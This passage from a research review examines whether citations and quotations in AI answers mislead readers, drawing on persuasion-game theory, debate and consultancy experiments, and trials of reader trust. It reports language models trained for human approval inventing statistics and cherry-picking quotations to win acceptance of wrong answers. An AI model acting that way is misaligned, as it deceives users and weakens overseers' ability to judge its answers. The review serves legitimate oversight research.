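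A simple calculation shows how far genuine quotations can mislead. Suppose ten independent studies test a claim, and three favour it while seven go against it. If each study is twice as likely to favour the claim when it is true as when it is false, and twice as likely to go against it when it is false as when it is true, then each favourable study doubles the odds that the claim is true and each unfavourable one halves them.

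A reader starts with even odds and sees only the three favourable studies. Each one doubles the odds, bringing them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Each of the other seven studies would halve the odds, bringing them down to 1 to 16, or 6%. The reader has made no mistake and every quotation is accurate, but the model's selection makes a claim that is probably false look probably true.

Best-of-n can produce this selection by luck. If a model picks three of the ten studies at random, the chance that all three favour the claim is 1 in 120. The chance of getting at least one such answer is about 3% over 4 attempts, 13% over 16 and 41% over 64. If raters find that answer the most convincing, the reward model will tend to choose it.

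However, a random pick is 35 times more likely to contain three studies against the claim than three for it. If raters were just as happy with an answer that cited only studies against the claim, selection would usually favour the right conclusion. A preference for convincing evidence therefore favours falsehoods only if raters also lean towards the claim, for example because they already believe it or because the question takes it for granted. This is probably why Nakano and colleagues expected the problem to be worse on difficult or subjective questions. GopherCite's format could have a similar effect, because the model wrote its claim before it chose the quotation.

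### What a sceptical reader can infer

The reader in this example naively treats the three studies as all the evidence. Economists have long studied more suspicious audiences. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a "persuasion game" between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has a fixed number of facts about a product and earns more if the buyer buys more. He may withhold facts but can't misstate them. A model that must quote word for word is in roughly the same position.

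Milgrom proves that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters. The salesman could always show all his facts, so he will never choose a report that makes the product look worse than they do, and no product gets less credit than it deserves. But a buyer who understands how salesmen behave is right on average, so no product can get too much credit either. The buyer avoids giving too much credit by assuming the worst about anything missing. A reader who knew that there were ten studies, and that the model would quote every favourable one, would count the seven missing studies as unfavourable and arrive at 6%.

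Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one shown. In the example, a reader who knows that an answer has room for only three quotations learns only that at least three of the ten studies favour the claim. This would happen 99.7% of the time if the claim were true and 70% of the time if it were false, so the quotations are very weak evidence for the claim.

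The buyer's inference depends on knowing how many facts the salesman has. Milgrom mentions the case where the buyer can't verify this number but doesn't explore it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises later work, including papers by Dye and Shin, which found that full disclosure no longer occurs when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove that there is no more. Suppose the reader thinks there are either three studies or ten, with equal probability, and knows that the model quotes all the favourable ones and hides the others. The table shows what readers with different assumptions should conclude from the same three quotations.

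| What the reader assumes | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only these three studies exist | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Ten exist, and the answer had room for only three | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Three or ten exist, with equal probability, and the model quoted every favourable one | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| Ten exist, and the model quoted every favourable one | 1 to 16 | 6% |

A reader who is 51% confident in the claim has learned almost nothing. The claim deserved 89% confidence if the model found only three studies and 6% if it left out seven others, so the reader is either too sceptical or much too trusting. Suspicion keeps readers from being wrong on average, but it can't recover the missing studies, and it makes them trust honest answers less.

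Real people are often less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested a case closer to citations, in which the sender picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool. Their results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions, so it partly describes how people behave when evidence is selected, even if its perfectly sceptical buyer is an idealisation.

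Readers of cited answers are in a worse position than Milgrom's buyer. They usually don't know what the model found, and someone who looks up a fact and moves on may never learn that it was wrong. They also may not know which way the evidence leans. A buyer knows that a salesman wants to sell, but a reader has no particular reason to expect a language model to favor a drug. The best readers can do is assume that the model chose its evidence to support whatever answer it gave, and few people are likely to read a search result that way.

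### Why the developers used references anyway

Both teams knew the risks of references but still chose them because answers without references seemed worse. Raters would still have rewarded convincing answers, but would have had less to check them against. In the ten-study example, a model without citations could describe all ten studies as favourable, and a reader who believed this would reach odds of 1,024 to 1. A model that has to quote real studies could quote at most three favourable ones.

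Nakano and colleagues give transparency as a reason for citing sources, along with better feedback for training. Researchers could inspect WebGPT's whole browsing session, and users could follow its sources to judge the facts. The browsing record partly addresses the problem of unknown evidence, since it shows which pages the model opened but did not quote. But it can't show what other searches would have found, and raters worked from the saved extracts.

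Ratings of evidence also gave GopherCite a way to decline questions. When Menick and colleagues had the system reply "I don't know" to the 30% of questions where its best answer had the lowest reward scores, the share of remaining answers that were Supported and Plausible rose from 80% to over 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5. This helps users when the evidence is visibly poor, but it offers little protection against cherry-picking, because a well-chosen quotation earns a high score and the system answers instead of declining.

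Neither team thought references would be enough on their own. Both suggested debate, in which models also look for evidence against an answer, to show the rater the missing studies.

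## Experiments with models that argue from selected quotations

To test whether well-chosen evidence can persuade people to accept a wrong answer, researchers need questions that they can answer and their judges can't. Many have used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories. People with time to read the whole passage can usually find the right answer, but those who get only a minute or two, or a handful of quotations, have to rely on whoever is arguing for an answer.

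### Training a model to convince people

Wen and colleagues taught a small model, Llama 2, to pick one of two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for it. One answer was right, and the other was the wrong option that earlier readers had found most tempting. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to raise the model's score from a reward model, and they tried two reward models. One predicted how people would judge arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

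Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the model's arguments on 250 questions. They could check quotations against the passage, but they had only three minutes per question and generally used the full time. A correct verdict doubled their pay.

| | Reward based on QuALITY judgements | Reward based on Chatbot Arena votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of answers approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points |
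| Model's accuracy | barely changed | barely changed |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. The number of answers affected can be estimated from the changes in approval and error rates, assuming the model's accuracy stayed the same. On that assumption, the QuALITY reward led evaluators to accept about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones per 100 questions. With the Chatbot Arena reward, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one.

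The model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. Asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read, both versions wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money. The original model offered only general reasoning, while the trained model produced what looked like quotations, with figures for the billions that open access would add to the British and American economies. An evaluator accepted the trained model's answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Even real figures for national economies would not have shown that publishers' income would rise.

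The trained model also cherry-picked quotations. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in one story, are robots or aliens. The model wrongly argued that they are aliens and quoted lines that fitted an alien race. Wen and colleagues note that such selective quotations cause trouble even for evaluators who check them.

This looks like the behaviour that Nakano and colleagues predicted for WebGPT, but it only weakly supports their prediction. Wen and colleagues describe examples of selected and invented evidence without counting how often each occurred. They list only the question and the answer options as the model's input during training, and their reward models were given the argument but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model had no way to get better at answering and faced no penalty for inventing quotations.

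Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They think major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, may explain much of the results. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

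This criticism does not change the finding that human evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers while they had the passage at hand. But it means the experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary training on ratings makes a model argue this way.

### One adviser with genuine quotations

Other researchers skipped the training and told an expert which answer to defend. In this format, called consultancy, a single expert argues for the assigned answer, which is right half the time, while a judge asks questions and then decides. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the model has learned to defend whatever it says.

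Their experts were people, mostly members of New York University's debate team, who had read a QuALITY story that the judge could not see. In each round a consultant could write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 copied from the story. The software highlighted the copied text in yellow, so the judge knew that every highlighted word came from the story.

Judges reached the right answer in 74% of 96 consultancies. When the consultant was defending the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. If consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often, judges accepted right answers about 88% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants supplied about 400 characters of new quotation per round, more than experts did in any of the other formats that Michael and colleagues tested, so they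 did not mislead judges by quoting too little.

In the same experiment, GPT-4 was much worse than people at defending wrong answers. Judges accepted only 13% of the wrong answers it defended and rejected 26% of the right ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could spot the model's badly executed lies, but could never fully rule out that it was lying when it was honest.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and selected the most persuasive. A program compared each quotation with the story being debated, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. In a survey of 16 judges during the project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

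With a consultant's help, 21 trained judges were right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The 78% is an average over consultants who argued for right and wrong answers, so judges accepted right answers 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones. They therefore accepted wrong answers at most 44% of the time, and less often unless they accepted every right answer.

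Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all the mistaken verdicts. In 74% of those from consultancies, the judge could not extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that plausibly supported their answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence and got none, but they couldn't tell from this that the consultant was hiding something, because an honest consultant would have had none to give. A buyer in Milgrom's game who doesn't know how many facts the salesman has faces the same problem. Checking that quotations are verbatim prevents consultants from making them up, but not from leaving out evidence against their answer.

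Still, quotations helped the judges overall. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge in one version and varied what the experts could submit. The judge was least accurate when it saw arguments without quotations, and most accurate when it saw quotations without arguments. Genuine quotations favoured the right answer even when the expert chose them to mislead, while the prose around them gave the expert defending the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead. If people respond the same way, a quotation alone is less likely to mislead them than a fluent paragraph built around it.

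Khan and colleagues also provide a closer test of the WebGPT prediction than Wen and colleagues do. They increased the number of drafts, which they ranked with a model that, like WebGPT's raters, could not see the full text. Consultants became more persuasive whether they defended right or wrong answers, but those defending wrong answers gained more, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suspect that models already argue well for right answers after their usual training, so they have more room to improve when arguing for wrong ones.

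The pattern is not universal and evidently depends on the set-up. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers trained consultants to persuade a model judge, again GPT-4-Turbo, in a single turn. The judge became more accurate as the consultants became more skilled.

Fiction is useful in these experiments because judges have no prior opinions about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead used real claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued that a claim was true or false and cited sources the researchers had given it. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a search engine giving a cited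 answer.

Overall, consultancy left judges slightly less accurate than before, at 60.0% instead of 61.4%. The average hides large movements in both directions:

| | Judge right before | Judge right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultant defends the right answer (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer (230 sessions) | 39% wrong, 61% right | 37% |

When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the share of judges who held it rose from 39% to 63%, and about half of those who had started with the right answer gave it up. Judges with mainstream views were more easily swayed, and 60% of them abandoned a correct answer when the consultant argued against it. They also became overconfident. Consultancy raised confidence by 20 points among mainstream judges who started and stayed wrong, about twice as much as debate did.

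### Adding an opponent

In a debate, a second expert defends the other answer and can quote what the first one left out. The WebGPT and GopherCite teams hoped debate would expose cherry-picking, but the earliest tests were discouraging.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions, each with one to three quotations from the passage. Then 194 online workers chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the passage. Accuracy varied a little with how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, so each result is a range. Workers were right 63% to 70% of the time with the passage alone. Adding both sides' quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%, but adding the arguments as well did not raise it further (68% to 72%).

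Each additional quotation made workers 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, or 4.2 points when it came with an argument. Some of this effect may be reasonable, since a right answer is probably easier to support, but it suggests that people partly judge an answer by how much evidence is quoted rather than how strong that evidence is.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up by Parrish and colleagues, tested whether the arguments had failed because neither writer had answered the other. It added counter-arguments with their own quotations, selected 16 of the better judges and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges could also abstain. Those who saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, while those who saw only the passage and quotations were right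 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results gave no sign that rebuttals helped.

Debate did much better in later experiments, where judges could not see the passage. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues' judges were right in 88% of debates between models, compared with 78% of consultancies. The accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' judges rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. The table shows how this affected wrong answers.

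| Experiment | Wrong answer accepted with one adviser | Wrong answer accepted after a debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 40% | 16% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 13% | 22% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | at most 44% | 12% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 63% | 30% |

Adding an opponent at least halved how often judges accepted wrong answers from an adviser that could lie well. Debate did not help judges when the adviser was a poor liar, as GPT-4 was in 2023. That exception matters less now because newer models have defended wrong answers convincingly.

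The correction depends on the honest side finding the right quotation. In 67% of the mistaken verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates, the expert defending the right answer had quoted badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the mistakes in their debates to missed evidence. Both teams consider this hopeful, because more skilled debaters should miss less. Debaters defending the wrong answer would presumably improve too, but when Khan and colleagues made debaters on both sides more persuasive, their model judge became more accurate.

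An opponent may also help without replying. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compares one-turn debates, in which neither side can respond, with pairs of consultants who argue for opposite answers. The judge saw the same format in both cases and was equally accurate before training. After training, it was more accurate with the models that had learned to beat an opponent. Competition during training apparently taught them arguments that were more useful to a judge.

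The most recent human experiments are larger and less favorable to debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology, with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the expert. After a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. This confirms the advantage of debate over consultancy with a current model, but even after a debate, judges chose the wrong answer 42% of the time.

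Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden source text and no system for verifying quotations. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right. The low final accuracy is consistent with that warning, but the two studies also used different questions, judges and models, so the lack of verified quotations may not be the reason.

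Presentation can sway judges even when both sides stick to the facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate who was guilty in short detective stories, using only evidence from the story. In some versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a human bias, for example by adding professional-sounding jargon or logical fallacies. Among 369 judges, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

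Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one model judge, so the 8.6-point figure does not estimate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. The sample was also too small to show which technique worked. One technique, making the argument longer, involved adding another supporting reason, so part of the shift may have come from substance. But an opponent with the same access to the evidence did not cancel the effect.

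### How these tests differ from a search answer

The experts in these experiments defended the wrong answer about half the time because the researchers told them to. A search system chooses its own answer and is usually right more than half the time. This weakens the case for debate, because an opponent helps people reject a wrong answer but also makes them doubt a right one. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a single consultant defend the right answer, but only 70% of the time after a debate.

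If judges kept the same habits with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would end up right in about 79% of cases with a single adviser (0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37%) and in 70% with a debate. The single adviser does better overall once the model is right more than about 70% of the time. With the human experts in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the threshold is about 86%. Judges would still accept fewer of the model's wrong answers with a debate.

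Judges would probably not keep the same habits outside the experiment, however. Michael and colleagues' participants took turns as judges and experts, so they knew that an expert might be lying. The judges also saw both possible answers from the start, even in consultancy. A person who asks a search system a question usually sees one answer and no hint of what the rival answer would be, so they have less reason to ask for the evidence against it. In these respects the experiments may understate how often people accept a wrong answer with good quotations.

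The stories also make the judge's task easier because what a narrator reports is normally true in the story, so a judge who sees a verified quotation rarely has to ask whether the source is reliable. An opponent can also read all 5,000 words of the evidence and find the passage that a consultant left out. On the web, sources can be wrong, and either side of a dispute can often find a page that agrees with it. Khan and colleagues leave open how well their results would apply to questions with far more evidence, such as scientific debates that draw on published literature.

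Most of the judges could not open the source to check for selective quotation, whereas a reader of a cited answer can follow the link or search for other pages. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators often could not get the answer right in three minutes, even with the full passage and a financial reason to do so.

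## Randomised experiments on readers' trust in cited answers

Researchers have also run trials in which ordinary readers are randomly shown answers with or without citations. In two trials, readers reported trusting answers more when they came with citations. In most trials that recorded whether readers accepted a wrong answer, citations reduced acceptance because the sources helped some readers reject it.

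### Relevant and random citations

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own. The researchers cut ChatGPT's answers to three sentences if they were longer, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

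The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. The citations were numerals after the answer, and hovering over one showed a web address. The researchers also randomly assigned participants who saw citations to get either valid or random ones. For valid citations, they searched Google for the text of the answer and attached the top results. For random ones, they attached addresses that had come up for other participants' questions.

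| Citations shown | Mean trust (out of 10) | Number of ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Answers with one or five citations scored significantly higher than answers with none. The difference between one and five was small enough to be due to chance.

These averages mix valid and random citations. To separate them, Ding and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the other features constant, as well as age, education and other personal details. The regression estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points. Random citations raised it by 0.268 points less, or about 0.13 points, so most of the gain disappeared when the citations had nothing to do with the answer.

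However, Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust rose "even when the citations were random". They don't report a significance test for the remaining 0.13 points. Given how much the ratings varied, the margin of error would be roughly 0.2 points either way, so the true effect of random citations could be zero. The one direct test they report covers only answers whose random citations a participant had checked by hovering over them. Those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant. This result is hard to interpret because people who check a citation may already have doubted the answer.

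The regression is also hard to reconcile with the raw averages. Slightly more participants saw valid citations (110) than random ones (87), so gains of 0.39 for valid citations and 0.13 for random ones should average about 0.28. The cited answers actually scored 0.40 higher than the uncited ones, and adjusting for personal details shouldn't make that much difference in a randomised trial. This may be because the researchers labelled everyone "valid" or "random", including people who saw no citations, and used these labels for everyone in the regression. The printed standard errors are about the size one would expect if they did. If so, the 0.268 partly compares people who saw no citations with each other, and can't be used to work out the effect of random citations.

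Participants hovered over a citation for only about a tenth of the cited answers. The rest of the time, a random citation looked the same as a valid one, so it is hard to see how random citations could have reduced trust so much. Participants who checked a random citation also did not rate the chatbot's later answers lower. Part of the gap in trust may reflect chance differences between the people in each group.

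Such accidents matter more than the printed significance levels suggest. The regression commands treat about 3,000 ratings as if they came from 3,000 people, although each person gave ten, and a trusting person probably gives high scores throughout. If the correlation between ratings from the same person were 0.3 (an invented figure), the margins of error would nearly double. The effect of having citations would still be significant, but the drop in trust from random citations would not.

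A more basic limitation is that nobody checked whether the answers were right. If ChatGPT answered most of these questions correctly, the extra trust may have been deserved. The researchers also added the "valid" citations only after ChatGPT had produced the answers. Ding and colleagues have good evidence that numerals after an answer raise the trust people report, but they can't tell from their data whether the numerals led anyone to believe something false.

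### Links, labels and highlighting in AI search

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger trial, on 4,927 people chosen to match the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Li and Aral registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They put nine queries to Google's AI search feature, including whether gun control would lead to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines, and showed every participant the answers.

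Six groups saw the same text, each presented differently. One group saw the plain AI answers, and another saw the text laid out as an ordinary search result, with a statement that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw the AI answers with clickable links, coloured highlighting of certain and uncertain statements, the share of users who had supposedly found the information helpful, or an introduction to how AI search works.

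Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a 7-point scale. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating, then averaged all five ratings to get a trust score. They also asked how willing participants were to share the answer with a friend.

| Change in presentation | Trust | Willingness to share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links added to the plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
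| Ordinary search result instead of an AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Introduction to AI search added | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Highlighting added | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only uncertain statements highlighted, instead of both kinds | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Negative feedback from users instead of positive | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| One link invalid, instead of all valid | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Links raised trust only slightly, given that trust scores typically varied by more than a full point. Highlighting doubtful statements had a larger effect. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree.

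Li and Aral write in their abstract that links and citations raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". The change they tested was mild. For seven of the nine answers, they prepared a version with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. They kept the other links Google had supplied. Each participant in the links group saw the altered version of three answers.

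One bad link changed trust in an answer by −0.02, with a margin of about 0.03 either way, so the effect was very small. Most of the bad links probably went unopened, since the links group averaged only about a third of a click more per page than the group with plain answers. This design can't show how trust would change if every link were bad.

Two answers that Li and Aral left out of their comparison of valid and invalid links may be more revealing. They were excluded because Google had already got them wrong. The answer on government policy to fight inflation listed higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the article's title mentioned deflation. They had no significant effect on trust in the other answer, which gave too narrow an age range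 for a vaccine booster. Two answers are limited evidence, but Li and Aral identify no others in the experiment as wrong.

Li and Aral also report that people trust AI search less than ordinary search on average, but this difference may well be noise. Their main comparison of the groups treated several ratings by one person as independent, a problem it shares with Ding and colleagues' analysis. Li and Aral also ran a check that avoids this problem, which Ding and colleagues did not. They reshuffled people among the groups 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced an effect as large as the real one. This happened in 27% of the shuffles for the difference in trust between AI and ordinary search, but in only 2% for willingness to share and 3% for the effect of links on trust, so those two results are more credible.

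The nine queries make overtrust hard to assess. Five were about policy disputes without settled answers, and Li and Aral didn't score how accurate the answers were, so higher trust in an answer about gun control could be an improvement or a mistake.

The subject of the questions may also have limited the effect of links. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers based on retrieved documents, then measured how various explanations changed the choice. Naming the sources had the strongest positive effect, but only for factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored it on subjective ones. In Li and Aral's study, links likewise made no significant difference to trust in answers on gun control, immigration and tax.

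Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, used answers that they knew to be right or wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, that was five times too high. They showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about houseplants, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, some had a statement of the chatbot's confidence, some had both and some had neither.

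Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 respectively. Answers with source icons alone scored 3.79, not significantly more than answers with neither icons nor a confidence statement. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, any effect of the icons and confidence statements on trust disappeared.

Warren and colleagues average over right and wrong answers in the comparisons they report between types of screenshot, so icons could have made wrong answers slightly more believable and right ones slightly less so without affecting the results. Still, the experiment is large enough to suggest that icons nobody can open have little effect on an ordinary reader's judgement of a single answer.

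### Accepting right and wrong answers

The most informative trial on overtrust comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In it, 308 people answered factual questions with help from "Theta", a made-up AI system that was right half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). The researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

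Each participant answered eight questions. Theta gave a one-sentence answer, either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable links, or both. In the table, an answer is accepted if the participant's final answer agreed with Theta's. Confidence is how sure the participant was of that final answer.

| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
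| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare answer | 67% | 78% | 4.9 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% | 5.4 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 5.6 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding links to a bare answer lowered the false acceptance rate by 10 percentage points.

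That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of citations, because chatbots rarely give an answer without an explanation. When links were added to answers that already had explanations, acceptance of wrong answers fell by about 6 points and acceptance of right ones rose by about 2. People accepted wrong answers almost equally often when they saw the answer alone (78%) and when they saw it with both an explanation and links (77%), because the fluent explanation offset nearly all the protection from the links.

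The best way to present an answer depends on how often the model is right. With Theta, which was right 50% of the time, people gave the correct answer most often when they saw links without an explanation (53%, against 51% with both). If they had behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would have given the correct answer 74% of the time with both, 72% with only an explanation and 69% with only links. Links help at both accuracy levels, but leaving out the explanation helps only when the model is often wrong.

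The confidence ratings are less reassuring. When Theta was wrong and gave a bare answer, participants were right 22% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.9 out of 7 on average. When Theta's wrong answer came with links, participants were right 32% of the time, but their average confidence was higher, at 5.4. Links may have made people more confident in wrong answers even while reducing the number they accepted. The averages can't settle this because they include people who rejected Theta's answer.

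Whether people opened the links made a difference. The figures below combine answers with and without explanations.

| | Participant correct when Theta was right | Participant correct when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No links | 73% | 20% |
| Links, none opened | 75% | 24% |
| At least one link opened | 82% | 37% |

People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even so, if unopened links made wrong answers seem more trustworthy, people who ignored the links would probably have done worse than people who saw none, but they did slightly better. After opening a link, people still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

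The links were unusually good. Kim and colleagues collected them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all were real and relevant and tended to contain accurate information, so they often contradicted wrong answers. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

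### Passages on the page

Other trials showed readers the evidence directly, so they didn't need to click. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true, and asked which were true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia. ChatGPT also judged the claims and got 78% of them right.

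The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One saw only the claims. Another saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with its explanation. The fourth saw both, and the explanation cited the paragraphs. The last group saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one for the claim and one against it.

| What the group saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
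| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation with citations, and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People shown only the explanation accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Adding citations and paragraphs reduced this to 57% without reducing acceptance of correct verdicts. With 16 people in each group, the reduction is not statistically significant. But it is probably real, because a similar drop occurred in the Theta experiment when links were added to an explanation.

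Readers were more accurate on claims that ChatGPT got wrong when they had only the paragraphs (54%) than when they also had its explanation (43%), though this difference too could be chance. Readers with both still spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, compared with 1.0 minute for those with only the explanation, and most said they had based their judgement on the paragraphs. Apparently a confident verdict can sway readers even while they are looking at the evidence against it.

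Quotations inside an explanation also seem to have been somewhat persuasive. One of the most common reasons participants gave for agreeing with ChatGPT was that its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Si and colleagues didn't vary whether explanations contained quotations, so the evidence for this effect is participants' own accounts of why they agreed.

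Hearing both sides had much the same effect as debate did in the experiments with judges. People caught more of ChatGPT's errors, but they also rejected more of its correct verdicts. Their overall accuracy was no better than with the Wikipedia paragraphs.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separated evidence from argument more cleanly. Its 162 participants judged answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third group saw an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

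Irons and colleagues report how often each group accepted answers and how often it judged them correctly. These two figures give approximate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

| Evidence | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 91% | 26% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% |

The paragraphs did not mislead people, even though a program had picked them for their resemblance to the answer, whether or not the answer was right. If anything, readers became too sceptical and rejected some correct answers, mainly those that summarised a longer stretch of the article. The explanation led people to accept nearly every answer and raised their trust in the AI that produced them from 4.1 to 5.4 out of 7. But they didn't report trusting the explanation any more than the other groups trusted the article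 or the paragraphs.

Irons and colleagues had no group that saw no evidence, so their results can't show whether any of the evidence they tested was better than none. They also dropped data from articles where participants had hardly opened the supporting material. The 19% therefore applies to people who looked at the evidence, and may not apply to people who see a citation but don't open it.

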